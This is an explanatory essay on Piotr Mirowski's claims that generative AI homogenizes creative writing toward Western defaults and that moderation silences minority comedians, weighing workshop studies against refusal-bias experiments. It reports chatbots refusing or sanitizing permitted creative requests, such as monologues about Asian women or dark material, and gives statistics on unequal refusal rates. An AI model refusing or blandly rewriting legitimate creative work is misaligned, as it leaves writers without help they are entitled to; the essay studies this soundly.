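# Piotr Mirowski on homogenization, bias and cultural harms of generative AI

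## What does Mirowski argue, and what is the argument based on?

Piotr Mirowski is a Polish-born computer scientist and actor. He does research at Google DeepMind and directs Improbotics, a theatre company whose performers appear on stage with language models. He and various co-authors have asked comedians, playwrights and screenwriters to write with generative AI (software that produces text or images on request) and have published the participants' opinions of it.

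Mirowski argues that when many people write with the same few models, their work becomes more alike, which is called homogenization. Their writing drifts toward a hegemonic viewpoint, the outlook of a socially dominant, mostly Western group that passes for the neutral default. He also argues that when developers add filters and train models to refuse offensive requests, these measures can silence the minorities they are meant to protect. He concludes that a model for creative use should follow values that a particular community has agreed on, rather than one set for all users.

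The evidence is mostly testimony, and its main source is *A Robot Walks into a Bar* (Mirowski, Love and colleagues, 2024), a workshop study with twenty comedians. The comedians said that the models wrote bland jokes and that moderation erased minority groups. The four authors themselves proposed aligning models with communities. Some of the bluntest statements about blandness are Mirowski's own, from interviews.

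### From improvisation to language models

Mirowski took his doctorate at New York University in 2011 under Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, according to a biography from ZHdK, the Zurich University of the Arts. At DeepMind he worked on navigation and on weather and climate forecasting. In Reuters' *The promise and perils of AI in theatre* (2026), he recalls starting improvised comedy as a computer science student in France and later training part-time at the London School of Dramatic Art. He noticed that adults find it hard to say the first thing that comes to mind, whereas a program that predicts the next word can always produce a response. So he built a language model from scratch, trained it on subtitles and film dialogue, and took it to a small London theatre.

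In 2016 Mirowski met Kory Mathewson, a robotics researcher and improviser from Edmonton, Canada, who had had the same idea. They performed with AI as HumanMachine and founded Improbotics. At first, their robot, A.L.Ex, produced non sequiturs that the human cast had to justify. Later the company often replaced it with a "Cyborg", an actor who speaks AI-generated lines received through an earpiece or augmented reality glasses. Mirowski describes the AI in this arrangement as "a stochastic parrot generating answers all the time", and says a human picks the best one (Confino, 2025, *Why a DeepMind AI researcher thinks there's a connection*).

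Improbotics is not part of Mirowski's DeepMind job, according to a footnote in Mirowski and Barale (2025), *Fabula*, an interview in the journal *Itinera*. But the two overlap in practice. Mathewson also worked at DeepMind and co-wrote the studies of scriptwriters and comedians, and Improbotics performs at the Edinburgh Festival Fringe, where the researchers held the first comedy workshop. Mirowski's most recent study with writers, Mirowski, Wedin and colleagues (2026), *Fabula*, lists him at Google DeepMind in June 2026. Two months later, Reuters introduced him as a visiting researcher at Goldsmiths, University of London, and did not mention DeepMind.

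### How a language model comes to write, and to refuse

A language model is a program that estimates which token (a word or part of a word) is likely to come next in a text. Developers train it on an enormous body of text, adjusting its internal numbers, or parameters, so that its estimates fit that text. To write, the program draws a token at random according to its estimates, adds it to the text and repeats. Mirowski, Mathewson and colleagues (2022) used a model called Chinchilla in *Co-Writing Screenplays and Theatre Scripts with Language Models*. It has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens of web pages, books, news, computer code and Wikipedia. The more common a plot or phrasing is in the training text, the more often a model tends to produce it.

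A model at this stage continues text, and instruction tuning is the further training that teaches it to do what a user asks. Typically, people compare alternative answers, and the developer fits a second model to their preferences and uses it to train the first to give answers that people like. In 2021, researchers at the AI company Anthropic described the aims of such training as making models helpful, honest and harmless. Moderation overlaps with this training, because some refusals result from it and others from separate filters that check a request or an answer. Users see only the result, so the comedians, who in their testimony blamed the training data, the tuning and the filters in turn, had no way to tell which was responsible.

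Mirowski and colleagues take a sociotechnical view of harm, which considers the model together with its users, institutions and setting. They draw partly on Laura Weidinger and others, who wrote in 2023 that "context determines whether a given capability may cause harm". The relevant context is relational, and includes who is speaking, to whom, in what relationship, under which norms and for what purpose. A purely technical account looks for harm in the output, by counting slurs or stereotypes over many test prompts. But a slur is the same word whether a comedian has reclaimed it for a set about their own life or a stranger shouts it in the street. A technical test can also miss the harm of a refusal. A model that declines to write a joke about a comedian's life does well on the test because it has produced nothing offensive, but the comedian doesn't get the joke they asked for.

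Harm to a group can take several forms. Misrepresentation means the group appears in distorted form, for example when the women in a script are defined only by their relationships to other characters. Underrepresentation means the group or its writers appear too rarely. Erasure means the group or its perspective is missing from a model's output, for instance because the model refuses requests for it. In the comedians' paper, Mirowski and his co-authors treat erasure as a kind of underrepresentation. They report many examples of underrepresentation but only a few of what they call representational harm. More varied training data might help a group that rarely appears, but it would do little if a filter blocks the group's perspective.

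### Dramatron

The first study with writers predates ChatGPT. Language models could then take account of about 1,500 words at most, so long scripts became incoherent. Around 2021, Mirowski, Mathewson and the DeepMind researcher Richard Evans began work on Dramatron, which addressed this by working from the top down. The writer supplied a log line, a summary of the central conflict in a sentence or so. From this the model generated a title and a list of characters, then a plot as scene summaries, then location descriptions, and finally the dialogue of each scene. The results of earlier steps went into the prompts for later ones, and the writer could edit or regenerate the text at any point.

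*Co-Writing Screenplays and Theatre Scripts with Language Models* describes two-hour sessions in which fifteen theatre and film professionals tried the tool. The researchers had identified three risks in advance: biased or offensive output, the loss of work for writers, and copyright infringement. Participants raised all three unprompted. One said, "I am less sexist than the computer." Two playwrights noticed that both protagonists of their script were men and all the supporting characters were women. The professionals disagreed about plagiarism. One thought that plagiarising the corpus of scripts was a problem, while another, speaking of theatre that a company devises together, was willing to see reuse as homage.

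To address these risks, the researchers proposed keeping a human writer involved and being open about where the text came from. They suggested that writers check passages with a search engine or plagiarism detector, and left a systematic study of bias to future work. They also conceded that Dramatron's plot structure of rising action, climax and resolution was "characteristically Western". The designers introduced that bias through the prompts they wrote, so different training data would not have removed it.

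### The comedians' study

Bias moved to the centre of the next study, which appeared in 2024 at FAccT, an academic conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing. Drawing on earlier research and on their own experience with AI, the authors expected before they began that comedians would complain about four things:

- Stereotypes. Earlier work had documented sexism, racism, homophobia and a bias toward English in machine learning models.
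- Censorship. Automatic moderation on social media had suppressed posts by drag queens and posts in African-American Vernacular English, and the authors expected chatbots to treat comedy the same way.
- Missing context. A chatbot sees a few lines of text and knows nothing of the venue, the audience or the person who will tell the joke.
- Homogenization. If one model serves many fields, one perspective, often the dominant one, may spread through all of them.

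The researchers recruited twenty professional comedians who performed live and already used AI in their work. They looked for performers at the Edinburgh Fringe and in their own network, and tried to assemble a group diverse in language, culture, gender, sexuality, nationality and race. Ten comedians came to a workshop at the festival in August 2023, and ten more took part online in groups of three, four and three. Each session lasted three hours, and each participant received £300.

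After a short questionnaire about their background, participants spent about 45 minutes alone with a chatbot, trying to produce material they would be comfortable presenting. They could work in any language, and they used seven in total, including Hindi and Tamil. The Edinburgh group used ChatGPT-3.5 through a plain text window. The online participants used their own accounts with ChatGPT-3.5, ChatGPT-4 or Google's Bard.

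Participants then completed three surveys. In one, they rated their agreement, on a scale from 1 to 5, with nine statements such as "I'm proud of the comedy material written with the AI system". Another produced the Creativity Support Index (CSI), a score from 0 to 100 on which 50 is mediocre and 90 excellent. For this, participants rated the tool on exploration, expressiveness, immersion, enjoyment, collaboration and whether the results were worth the effort. They also compared these six factors in all fifteen possible pairs, choosing which of the two mattered more to them, and the factors they chose more often counted for more in their score. In the third survey, they could comment freely.

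The last hour was a focus group with two moderators, split evenly between the writing exercise and AI in comedy generally. Software transcribed the recordings, and the researchers checked the transcripts against their notes and removed anything that could identify a speaker. They then labelled the transcripts sentence by sentence, sorted the labels into themes and kept the themes that were consistent across the four groups. They judged that the data had by then reached saturation, the point at which more discussion yields no new themes. This ordinary qualitative method can establish what a group of people think and why, but it can't measure how often a model does something.

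The authors acknowledge that their sample was selective. They suspect that comedians who already use AI judged the tools more favorably than others would have. If so, the complaints about quality are more convincing. It is harder to say how the selection affected the complaints about censorship, since people who make shows about AI may have a stake in its politics. One participant had built a show around the question of who decides what is politically correct.

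The questions are a more serious weakness. Moderators asked participants what they could say about "the stereotypes in the outputs" and whether AI tools should "be allowed to be edgy". Mirowski and colleagues acknowledge that such leading questions may have biased the answers, and say they wanted to cover the four problems they had expected. Since the moderators raised stereotypes and moderation themselves, the fact that the comedians discussed them confirms rather little. The details the comedians gave, such as the wording of a refusal, are better evidence.

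The team collected no demographic data, to protect anonymity, so the study cannot show whether comedians from minorities met more refusals than the rest or scored the tools lower. Identity comes up only where a speaker mentioned it. The team also did not repeat the exercise with an unmoderated model, which would have helped to show what effect moderation had.

What the comedians' chatbots refused to write in August 2023 is also poor evidence of what current ones refuse, because Google has updated its models several times since. By February 2026, Fabula, the story-writing app that Mirowski and colleagues built at DeepMind, ran on Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The comedians also used simple prompts, and the authors themselves thought that more elaborate prompting, like Dramatron's, might have given better results.

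All four authors worked at Google DeepMind, and Bard was a Google product. Some participants asked the organisers which side they were on. The organisers replied that they wanted to build tools useful to artists and wanted the industry to listen to criticism. Working for Google would normally push authors toward a favourable verdict, but the published one is unfavourable, so the worry about their employer seems to me overrated compared with the worry about leading questions.

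The authors describe the paper as "an exploration of external perspectives rather than an endorsement of any one". This fits the chapters that report the focus groups, but it fits the discussion less well, because there the authors themselves recommend that developers turn from global to community-based alignment.

### Mirowski in his own voice

Mirowski is more direct in interviews than in the papers. He told Youngish Perspective's *In Conversation With* (2025) that A.L.Ex's suggestions became "more bland" in 2023, when the company began using a publicly available chatbot, and he attributed this to technology companies' efforts to make chatbots safe. The comedians' paper reports similar complaints from participants and criticises "helpful, honest and harmless" as a goal for creative tools, but in the interview Mirowski makes the causal claim himself. He is a good witness because he built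 the stage system and performed with it before and after the change. However, the switch replaced the whole model, including its training data, so his experience cannot show that safety training caused the blandness.

In Kat Masterson's *Improbotics Interview* (2025), he also predicts that the human experience audiences come for "simply cannot be automated, no matter how advanced AI technology will become". No study of his could support this prediction, and the paper reports a similar view only as the opinion of some of the comedians. According to the interview, the purpose of the shows was to demystify AI in 2016, public concern about bias arrived in 2023, and the purpose later became to question audiences about human agency.

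By August 2026 his worries had widened. He told Reuters that he was "extremely concerned" about how people use and deploy AI, and spoke of market forces, energy consumption and jobs in the creative industries. He has not turned against the tools. He said his new show was neither for nor against AI in theatre, and he had told Barale that he was firmly in the camp that wants to support writers, not replace them. He does not mention the silencing of minorities in any of these conversations, so that part of the argument rests on the comedians' paper.

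Mirowski told Reuters that surveys at the 2023 Fringe found audiences more enthusiastic afterwards about AI as a tool for human creativity and less positive about it as an autonomous storyteller. Branch and colleagues (2024) studied that run in *Designing and Evaluating Dialogue LLMs for Co-Creative Improvised Theatre*, and the slides of a later talk, *The Theater Stage as Laboratory* (Mirowski, Branch and Mathewson, 2025), give the counts. Of 104 answers, 39 were "more excited about using AI tools for creativity" and 8 were less interested, while 29 were less optimistic about robots as storytellers and 14 were more optimistic. These counts match the direction he described, though well under half of the people who answered reported each of the two changes.

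## Do language models make creative work blander and more Western?

The complaint that language models flatten creative work can mean three things. The first is that a single joke or scene is bland. The second is that texts different people write with AI resemble one another, which is homogenization in the strict sense. The third is that a model uses Western characters and Western story structures unless instructed otherwise.

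Blandness, sameness and Western bias can occur separately. A language model could give a thousand writers different but dull stories, or give them all the same good one. Texts can also become alike without becoming particularly Western. *Creative Convergence or Imitation?* (2026) describes an experiment in which the most popular Chinese language models all produced similar plots about a hero who sets out, conquers an enemy and triumphs.

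The three claims also need different evidence. A writer can recognize blandness from one page. Detecting similarity requires comparing many texts, and reliably detecting a default requires counting, for instance, how many of a hundred characters are white when the prompt doesn't mention race. Interviews with writers are therefore decent evidence of blandness but much weaker evidence of similarity.

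### Four proposed causes

Some of the comedians blamed the way models learn to predict likely words, since a joke depends on words the audience did not expect. One said that AI "is only adept at regurgitating tropes". Learning to predict likely words may explain why a typical output is dull, but not why a thousand outputs would vary less than the work of a thousand people. A model that had learned its training text perfectly, and drew words in the proportions it had learned, would produce rare phrases as often as people do. Something else must suppress them, possibly sampling settings such as a low "temperature", which makes likely words even more likely.

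Skewed training data better explains the Western default. If most stories in the training text have American characters, an American name is the most likely one when the prompt doesn't specify where a character is from. A comedian from the global south found the models "really lacking in references or authorship styles from this part of the world".

Tuning toward broad approval could cause both blandness and similarity. Suppose ten people compare a mild joke with a risky one. Three love the risky joke, and seven slightly prefer the mild one. The mild joke wins seven to three because the vote ignores how strongly people feel. Training then makes the mild joke more probable, possibly far above 70 percent, because the model earns a better score for giving the more popular answer. A comedian similarly said that something that fits everybody "probably will end up being nobody's favorite thing".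 *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026), a survey of research on output diversity, cites a 2024 experiment by Padmakumar and He in which essays people wrote with tuned models varied less in meaning than those written with untuned ones.

The last cause is that many writers use the same tool. Their lives and reading differ, but with the tool they all draw partly on the same set of probabilities, and none of them can notice because each sees only their own drafts. A rapper who tried Mirowski's app Fabula worried about other people "being funneled down the same generation path" and wondered whose story the result would be.

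### What the comedians got

The twenty comedians gave ChatGPT and Bard a mean Creativity Support Index of 54.6, with a standard deviation of 18.1. The mean was 50 for the August 2023 models and 60 for the December ones, but Mirowski and colleagues did not regard the difference as significant. With about ten people in each group, only a much larger difference would have been significant, and the groups also differed in setting and in the models they used.

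Most participants enjoyed the session, but most were not proud of the material and did not think it unique. The comedians compared it to "cruise ship comedy material from the 1950s, but a bit less racist". Six called the output bland or generic, and some could not fix this by changing their prompts. One said the only funny part was the joke they had put into the prompt. The models were more useful for first drafts, structure and setups, to which the comedians added the punchlines.

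The evidence for a Western default is a few specific failures. One participant switched the whole conversation to Indian languages, but the characters were still called Maria, Evan and Lexi. Another set a scene in Sweden and got names that were not typically Swedish. The Swedish case suggests the default is narrower than "Western", and perhaps closer to "American".

Participants who wrote in languages other than English, or in several languages, scored the tools higher on the CSI than the rest did, although one would expect lower scores if the models served other cultures worse. The subgroups were small, so chance may explain the difference. It also matters that the CSI measures creative support rather than cultural accuracy, since a tool can be helpful even when it gets names wrong. The participant who complained about the Swedish names also used the model as a translator and said that its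 details had sparked their imagination.

### Fabula and the "mainstream average"

Fabula, the DeepMind team's scriptwriting app, uses programs called "drama managers" to send Google's Gemini model a long series of prompts. Gemini first plans the story scene by scene, including what the audience should learn and feel in each. It then divides every scene into beats, passages of a few lines in which something dramatically significant happens, and finally writes the script. The writer can edit the plan, the beats or the script.

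For their study published in June 2026, Mirowski and colleagues consulted 42 experts, recruited through their own contacts and those people's contacts. Eighteen gave one-hour design interviews, 25 took part in three-hour writing sessions, and one person did both. Each session had 90 minutes for an introduction and individual writing, followed by a survey and an hour-long focus group. The app ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash at the time.

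Scores on the Creativity Support Index were highest among participants who called themselves novices or had worked in film, and lowest among theatre makers. That fits the app's design, which draws heavily on screenwriting manuals. Two writers who asked for a stage play kept getting a screenplay.

Writers praised Fabula's handling of structure more than its prose, which they called "generic", "corny" and "creative 101". Mirowski and colleagues describe the result as a "mainstream average" that lacks the deliberate rule-breaking of a distinctive voice. Writers who asked for the style of Brecht, Pinter or Cronenberg said it failed, though one had some success with Beckett. But some writers didn't mind mainstream writing. A screenwriter liked getting a script "that lots of people would want to watch", and another writer planned to use some of the one-liners for a drag queen.

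The writers also described the characters the model put in their stories. One deliberately gave no hints about the characters and found that they "were white and middle class". Another used gender-neutral terms and still got a white man in his forties. When a third asked for a Muslim character, the model supplied a generic Muslim name and changed nothing else. Although the moderators had asked whether any output was culturally inappropriate, these are concrete observations from several people working independently. Nobody counted how often such defaults occurred.

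### Whose idea of a story?

Some interviewees objected to the plan itself. A professor of global Anglophone literature contrasted Aristotle's *Poetics*, which emphasizes causality, with the *Nāṭya Shāstra*, an ancient Indian treatise on the performing arts, which approaches plot much more through the emotions a performance evokes. The professor added that Euro-American stories dwell on characters' inner lives, while South Asian stories focus more on events. On this view, a writer who puts Indian characters into Fabula may still get a Western story.

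The interviewers had prompted the objection by asking whether the hierarchy contained cultural assumptions and whether the need for conflict was Western. Fabula also leaves more room for affect than the contrast suggests, because every scene and beat in the plan has an entry for what the audience feels. Still, as with Dramatron, the bias comes from the designers' prompts, which ask for each important character's objective, stakes and obstacle, and for rising tension that ends in a crisis. Mirowski and colleagues say they chose elements common to most cultures, but they support this by citing Nick Lowe's *The Classical Plot and the Invention of Western Narrative*, an odd source for a claim about most cultures.

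The team's method of improving Fabula may have narrowed its stories further. They wrote 63 guidelines, drawn from textbooks on fiction and a test of creative writing. Programs standing in for writers produced stories with Fabula, and a Gemini model scored the stories from 1 to 5 on each guideline. The developers used the average scores to design new drama managers. The improved version of this automatic rater agreed fairly well with human annotators about which of two screenplays was better, with a correlation of 0.83.

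One guideline calls for a story without inconsistencies, and another for an ending that leaves the audience much less uncertain. A scene that is never explained loses points on both. If the developers keep whatever scores well, such scenes become rarer with each round. The non sequiturs that the Improbotics cast used to justify on stage would have scored badly. Other guidelines call for a fresh and unpredictable twist, so the rater can also reward surprises, though mainly ones that make sense afterwards. Mirowski and colleagues concede that the rater might filter out absurdities that experienced writers find useful, but they did not test whether it did. Two interviewees asked for more non sequiturs or an "absurdity dial".

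The team tried several countermeasures:

- Before planning a story, Gemini lists well-known stories to avoid.
- Some drama managers request several candidates in turn, each time with an instruction to avoid the earlier ones.
- When Fabula offers ideas for a story or scene, it discards any that are too close to past suggestions.
- To avoid reinforcing Western norms, the developers kept Western examples out of the prompts, imposed no particular plot shape and did not fine-tune Gemini (train it further on examples of their own).

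The last of these only avoids adding bias, since Gemini was already trained and tuned. Requesting several candidates may also achieve less than it seems to, because Gemini is then prompted to act as an expert editor and pick the best one, which could pull the stories back toward a single taste. Mirowski and colleagues do not report how much variety any of these steps added.

### Experiments that compare many texts

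Neither of Mirowski's studies measured similarity across a large number of outputs, so evidence of homogenization has to come from elsewhere. The most useful comparison includes human writers. In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, Thennal D K and Hatzel (2026) used 44 prompts from a Reddit forum for amateur fiction, with two human stories and two from each of ten models for every prompt. They used one story as a reference and asked which of two others had the more similar narrative.

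If authorship made no difference, a second story by the same author would win about half the time. It won 80 to 90 percent of the time for nearly all the larger models but 30.8 percent of the time for humans, so a person's story was usually closer to a model's than to another person's. The researchers conclude that models converge on a "mean" story, which is fairly close to each human story but lacks their variety. Software made most of these judgments, but on a sample of 100 it agreed with human annotators 82 percent of the time, compared with 86 percent agreement between the annotators themselves.

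Thennal D K and Hatzel also found evidence that tuning is one of the causes. They compared three versions of a small model, OLMo, from successive stages of its tuning. The version from before preference training repeated itself least of all the models, at 62.6 percent. In a separate test, a higher temperature made that version's stories noticeably more varied but had little effect on stories from the later versions. They left out the original, untuned model because it could not write coherent stories.

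A better-known but less secure result comes from *Artificial Hivemind*, in which Jiang and colleagues (2025) had 25 models each write 50 metaphors about time. They reported that the answers fell into two clusters, time as a river and time as a weaver. They also scored the similarity of answers to many other prompts, and about 61 percent of pairs scored above 0.8 out of a maximum of 1. As a baseline, they used pairs of answers to unrelated prompts, which score around 0.11.

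In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that any two sensible answers to the same question will exceed that threshold. When two answers to the same prompt expressed different ideas, the pair still scored above 0.8 in 20 to 32 percent of cases. The original rate is two to three times as high, so some convergence remains. In the original team's answers that they rechecked, the river appeared in 90.2 percent and the weaver in only 3.3 percent. Those answers show little variety, but people have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, and without human answers nobody can say whether the models do so more than people would.

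The most direct evidence that language models default to Western culture comes from Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*. They asked 60 people in India and 58 in the United States to write short texts about a favorite food, a public figure and a festival, and a short request for leave. About half, chosen at random, received autocomplete suggestions from OpenAI's GPT-4o. The suggestions tended toward pizza, sushi and Christmas.

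When writers used AI, the average similarity between Indian and American texts rose from 0.48 to 0.54, and the accuracy of a program that guessed the writer's country fell from 90.6 to 83.5 percent. On the leave requests, which mention no food or festivals, its accuracy fell from 82.9 to 60 percent, so AI changed more than the subject matter. Indian writers using AI moved toward the Americans' unaided style more than Americans using AI moved toward the Indians', though both shifts were small. The researchers also treated thousands of overlapping pairs of texts as independent observations, which makes the similarity results look more certain than they are. I would put more weight on the leave requests, where the effect was large and the topic didn't reveal the writer's country.

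Editing with AI can also make texts more alike. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) compared students' own revisions of 86 essays from 2021, before ChatGPT, with revisions of the same essays by three commercial models. The students made small changes in various directions, while all three models made larger changes in the same direction. Like the Indian and American texts, these essays were short nonfiction, and neither experiment shows what happens to a playwright who rewrites heavily.

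### Can prompting or tuning restore variety?

Language models seem to produce more varied writing when people give them varied material. According to *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (2026), prompts with an individual author's biography reduced the average similarity among AI-written fiction from 0.682 to 0.580. Texts written from the same biography, however, had a similarity of 0.71, so the gain came from using many different biographies, and a writer using only one would not have seen it. Similarly, the rapper who tried Fabula found most of the output inspiring and credited this to having "top-loaded it so much" with personal material.

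General requests for originality achieve less. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, the wording became more diverse and the most common idea became somewhat less frequent, but the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly. Thennal D K and Hatzel showed each model all the earlier stories and told it to write something as different as possible. The resulting stories were still much more similar to one another than to human stories. Some of Fabula's drama managers request new candidates in a similar way, so there is reason to doubt that this method makes plots much more varied.

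Fine-tuning can clearly cure blandness, at least in imitation. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, compared AI and expert human imitations of the same authors. When the AI was only prompted, readers trained in creative writing strongly preferred the human versions, with odds ratios of 0.16 for fidelity to the author's style and 0.13 for quality, where 1 means no preference and lower figures favor the human. After fine-tuning on an author's complete works, the figures were 8.16 and 1.87 in the AI's favor. Language models can therefore write prose that isn't bland, but the result shows little about whether they make writing more alike, because a model tuned on one novelist might write like that novelist for everyone who uses it. Mirowski and colleagues, who cite the result, add that writers mostly want to find their own voice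 and regard imitation as a contrived task.

Mirowski's own answer is about how people use the tools. He told Barale that a language model is "a way to sample potential outcomes based on a context" rather than an oracle with a definite answer, and that Fabula lets writers retry repeatedly. He also admitted that writers sometimes found its more improvisational mode inflexible, because it "continued along its own direction".

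The time metaphors show roughly how much sampling can help. In Schaeffer's own collection, 85 percent of the answers that used a single metaphor compared time to a river. A writer who drew five of those answers at random would get only rivers about 45 percent of the time, and would probably find something else with a few more tries. So the advice is sound for a patient writer, but it does less to reduce similarity between writers, because anyone who accepts the first suggestion will usually get the river.

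## Does moderation silence minority voices?

Mirowski and his co-authors argue that refusals harm minorities most. Their reasoning is roughly that a filter processes words without information about who wrote them, who will hear them or where. Words about identity and oppression occur both in abuse and in comedy by the people who suffer the abuse, so a filter easily mistakes one for the other. The model then refuses, which leaves the comedian nothing to edit, or rewrites the joke until nobody could object to it. A comedian who jokes about airport food will rarely notice this, but one who jokes about airport guards treating them as a terrorist may lose the whole routine.

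Moderation could silence minority voices without anyone intending it. If the argument is right, models should refuse harmless requests about minorities more often than equivalent requests about majorities, and researchers can test that.

### What the comedians ran into

In workshops that Mirowski and colleagues held, one participant asked the model for a comic monologue about Asian women. It replied that it was "committed to fostering a respectful and inclusive environment". Another participant said the model was "uncomfortable" writing about an Asian woman but readily wrote a monologue from the perspective of a white man. A third said it was "taking out the gay language" to make the material more acceptable. A fourth could not use the terms "white supremacy" or "terrorist", and complained of "having to use the language of the oppressor". This comedian expected people of color to face this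 obstacle more often because such topics matter more to them.

The two monologues are the most striking of these cases but a poor comparison, because one request was for a monologue about a group and the other was for a monologue in one man's voice. Jokes about a group turn into stereotypes more easily. A chatbot's answers also vary at random, so a request that fails once may succeed on the next try. Showing unequal treatment would require sending matched requests many times.

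A fifth comedian, who writes dark material, said the model stopped producing any because it "sort of thought I was going to commit suicide". That reaction is easier to defend, because a chatbot given only a few bleak lines can't reliably distinguish a comedian from a suicidal person, and mistaking a suicidal person for a comedian is far worse than the reverse. The case is a good example of missing context, but it has no obvious connection with minorities.

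Some participants had a separate complaint that models filter material too early in the writing process. Writers normally draft a crude version first and then decide whether it is weak, offensive or unfair to someone. One comedian said that AI models start filtering "before you have a chance to explore". Another thought the filtering unnecessary, since writers won't use output they dislike. This loss of control affects all writers. For example, four participants mentioned trouble with sexually suggestive material, which comedians of every background write. The complaint is a good reason to give writers more control, but it is not evidence that moderation treats minorities worse.

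### Offensive speech as resistance

The researchers used the word "censorship" in their hypotheses before any comedian used it. They took it from research on social media, where Razvan Amironesei and Mark Díaz had used it in 2023 to describe the suppression of posts such as those by drag queens or in African-American English. A hate speech detector learns from labeled examples that certain words often accompany abuse, and then relies on those words even when friends use them affectionately, so it will classify drag queens who greet each other with insults as abusive.

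Díaz and three co-authors had gone further in 2022, arguing that offensive language can be useful as well as harmless, because members of a minority use it to resist oppression and to reclaim words used against them. Mirowski and colleagues extend this to comedy using the distinction between punching up (mocking people with more power than oneself) and punching down (mocking people with less). The same sentence can do either, depending on who says it about whom, so a moderator, human or automatic, needs to know that context. Even then the answer may be unclear, since a rich gay comedian who mocks a poor straight man is punching both up and down.

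"Censorship" is still a strong word for a chatbot's refusal, because the comedian can write and perform the joke without the chatbot. In *Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor*, Kim, Son and colleagues (2026) cite the comedians' study for the more modest claim that excessive refusals limit access to creative tools. If those refusals mainly affect some groups, the harm is unequal access, which matters more as more writers depend on the tools.

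### What a public chatbot cannot know

Mirowski and colleagues accept that developers have safety reasons for keeping offensive language out of public chatbots. A comedy festival has age limits, trigger warnings and an audience that chose to come, but anyone can use a public chatbot and claim to be a comedian or a member of a minority. They suggest giving the model information about the setting and involving artists in the design of safety measures, but they don't specify a technical solution.

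Most of the refusals the comedians described look like plain misjudgments of content, which a developer could correct without checking who is asking. A monologue about Asian women, or a joke containing the word "terrorist", can be acceptable whoever asks for it. The difficulty of checking identity is more serious for slurs that only members of a group may use.

The objection that comedy also spreads hatred is harder to answer. In a footnote, Mirowski and colleagues acknowledge that people have used comedy to alienate social groups and spread stereotypes, but they class this as hate speech and exclude it from their argument. Developers can't set it aside, because a moderation filter is meant to separate hateful jokes from the rest. Any loosening of the filter will probably let some hateful jokes through, and the study of comedians has no data on how many.

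A further objection is that comedians can use a reclaimed slur because they belong to the group and answer to an audience, and software does neither. One participant could "only imagine how yikes" the result would be. Another replied, in effect, that "the responsibility for what we do with that material is on me". That reply holds when the model only drafts lines that a comedian will choose and speak, but it is weaker when the software addresses the audience itself, as the Improbotics robot did.

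### Who gets refused?

Kim and colleagues came closest to testing what the comedians described. They wrote 80 templates for joke requests, some benign and some malicious, each with blanks for the speaker and the target. They filled the blanks from 33 identities and sent 48,400 requests to five models. GPT-4o, one of the five, classified each answer as a refusal or not, and human annotators checked its classifications. The table gives the difference, in percentage points, between each model's refusal rate for jokes in the direction shown and its rate for the same jokes with the roles reversed.

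| Speaker and target | Claude 3.5 Haiku | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-Reasoner | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wealthy about poor | 67.5 | 58.8 | 61.3 | 27.5 | 3.8 |
| Straight about gay | 45.0 | 37.5 | 41.3 | 25.0 | 5.0 |
| Male about female | 32.5 | 25.0 | 38.8 | 21.3 | 6.3 |
| White about Black | 16.3 | 43.8 | 43.8 | 33.8 | 25.0 |

The models were stricter with the privileged speaker and refused punching down more than punching up, much as Mirowski and colleagues would want. If moderation simply silenced minorities, one would expect the opposite. Specifying that the speaker was blind also lowered refusals by 15.6 points on average, compared with requests that named only the target.

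The models still refused many requests for jokes by minority speakers. On average across the four models other than Grok, 41 percent of requests for a Chinese speaker's joke about Americans failed, compared with 71 percent for an American speaker's joke about Chinese people. Based on the reported percentages, GPT-4o refused 40 of 80 jokes by a Black speaker about white people, and 75 of 80 with the roles reversed. Many templates were requests for an attack or a stereotype, so many of these refusals may be reasonable. These comparisons all involve jokes by a member of one group about another, whereas the comedians were mostly trying to write about themselves.

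Kim and colleagues consider the gaps unfair in both directions. They start from the principle that changing only the identities in a request should not change the response, and they object that extra latitude treats some groups as weak. Díaz and colleagues need the opposite principle, because they think the speaker's identity can determine whether a joke is resistance or abuse. No model can satisfy both principles, so a developer must choose between them before calling any refusal rate biased.

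Unequal refusal can also protect people. Khorramrouz and Levy (2025), in *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, inserted 41 groups into 800 hateful requests and sent them to three models. The models refused more often when the target was transgender, Mexican, Jewish or Muslim, and less often when the target was a man or an American. For hateful requests, a higher refusal rate is better. But a model that has learned to respond cautiously whenever transgender people come up may also do so when a transgender comedian asks for help with a routine. That would produce the pattern the comedians reported even if the system had no hostility toward minorities.

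Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues (2024), in *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation*, tested five moderation services on more than half a million short posts and comments and about 24,000 longer texts, such as film and television summaries. For each of nine identity groups, they compared how often a service wrongly flagged harmless text about the group with how often it flagged harmless text overall. For most services, the rate for at least one group reached two or three times the overall rate.

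The services generally did worse on short texts about marginalized groups than on those about dominant groups, except for race. The pattern was less clear on the longer texts, which are closer to creative writing. Performance was poor across services on text about non-Christian religions, but OpenAI's flags and Anthropic's service did worst on text about men. Anthropic's service wrongly flagged about 25 percent of harmless texts about men, compared with 8 percent of harmless texts overall. This may be because plot summaries about men contain more violence, the most common theme among the wrongly flagged texts. The services also flagged text about disability as self-harm more often than other text, an error similar to the one the dark comedian described.

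These results partly support the argument. Mentioning an identity makes wrongful flagging more likely, often for stereotyped reasons. But minorities are not the only groups affected, at least in summaries of films and television.

### Reclaimed words

The evidence for unequal treatment is stronger where the words themselves are offensive. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) took 300 social media posts containing one of three slurs, each labeled by at least five members of the community concerned. They asked four general models and four moderation systems whether the slur was reclaimed or derogatory, then compared the answers with the community's majority label using Cohen's kappa, where 0 means the agreement expected by chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Across all three slurs, the scores ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. For the n-word, nearly all were below zero. One system, WildGuard,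 flagged every reclaimed post as harmful, although its developers built it to check requests to chatbots rather than social media posts.

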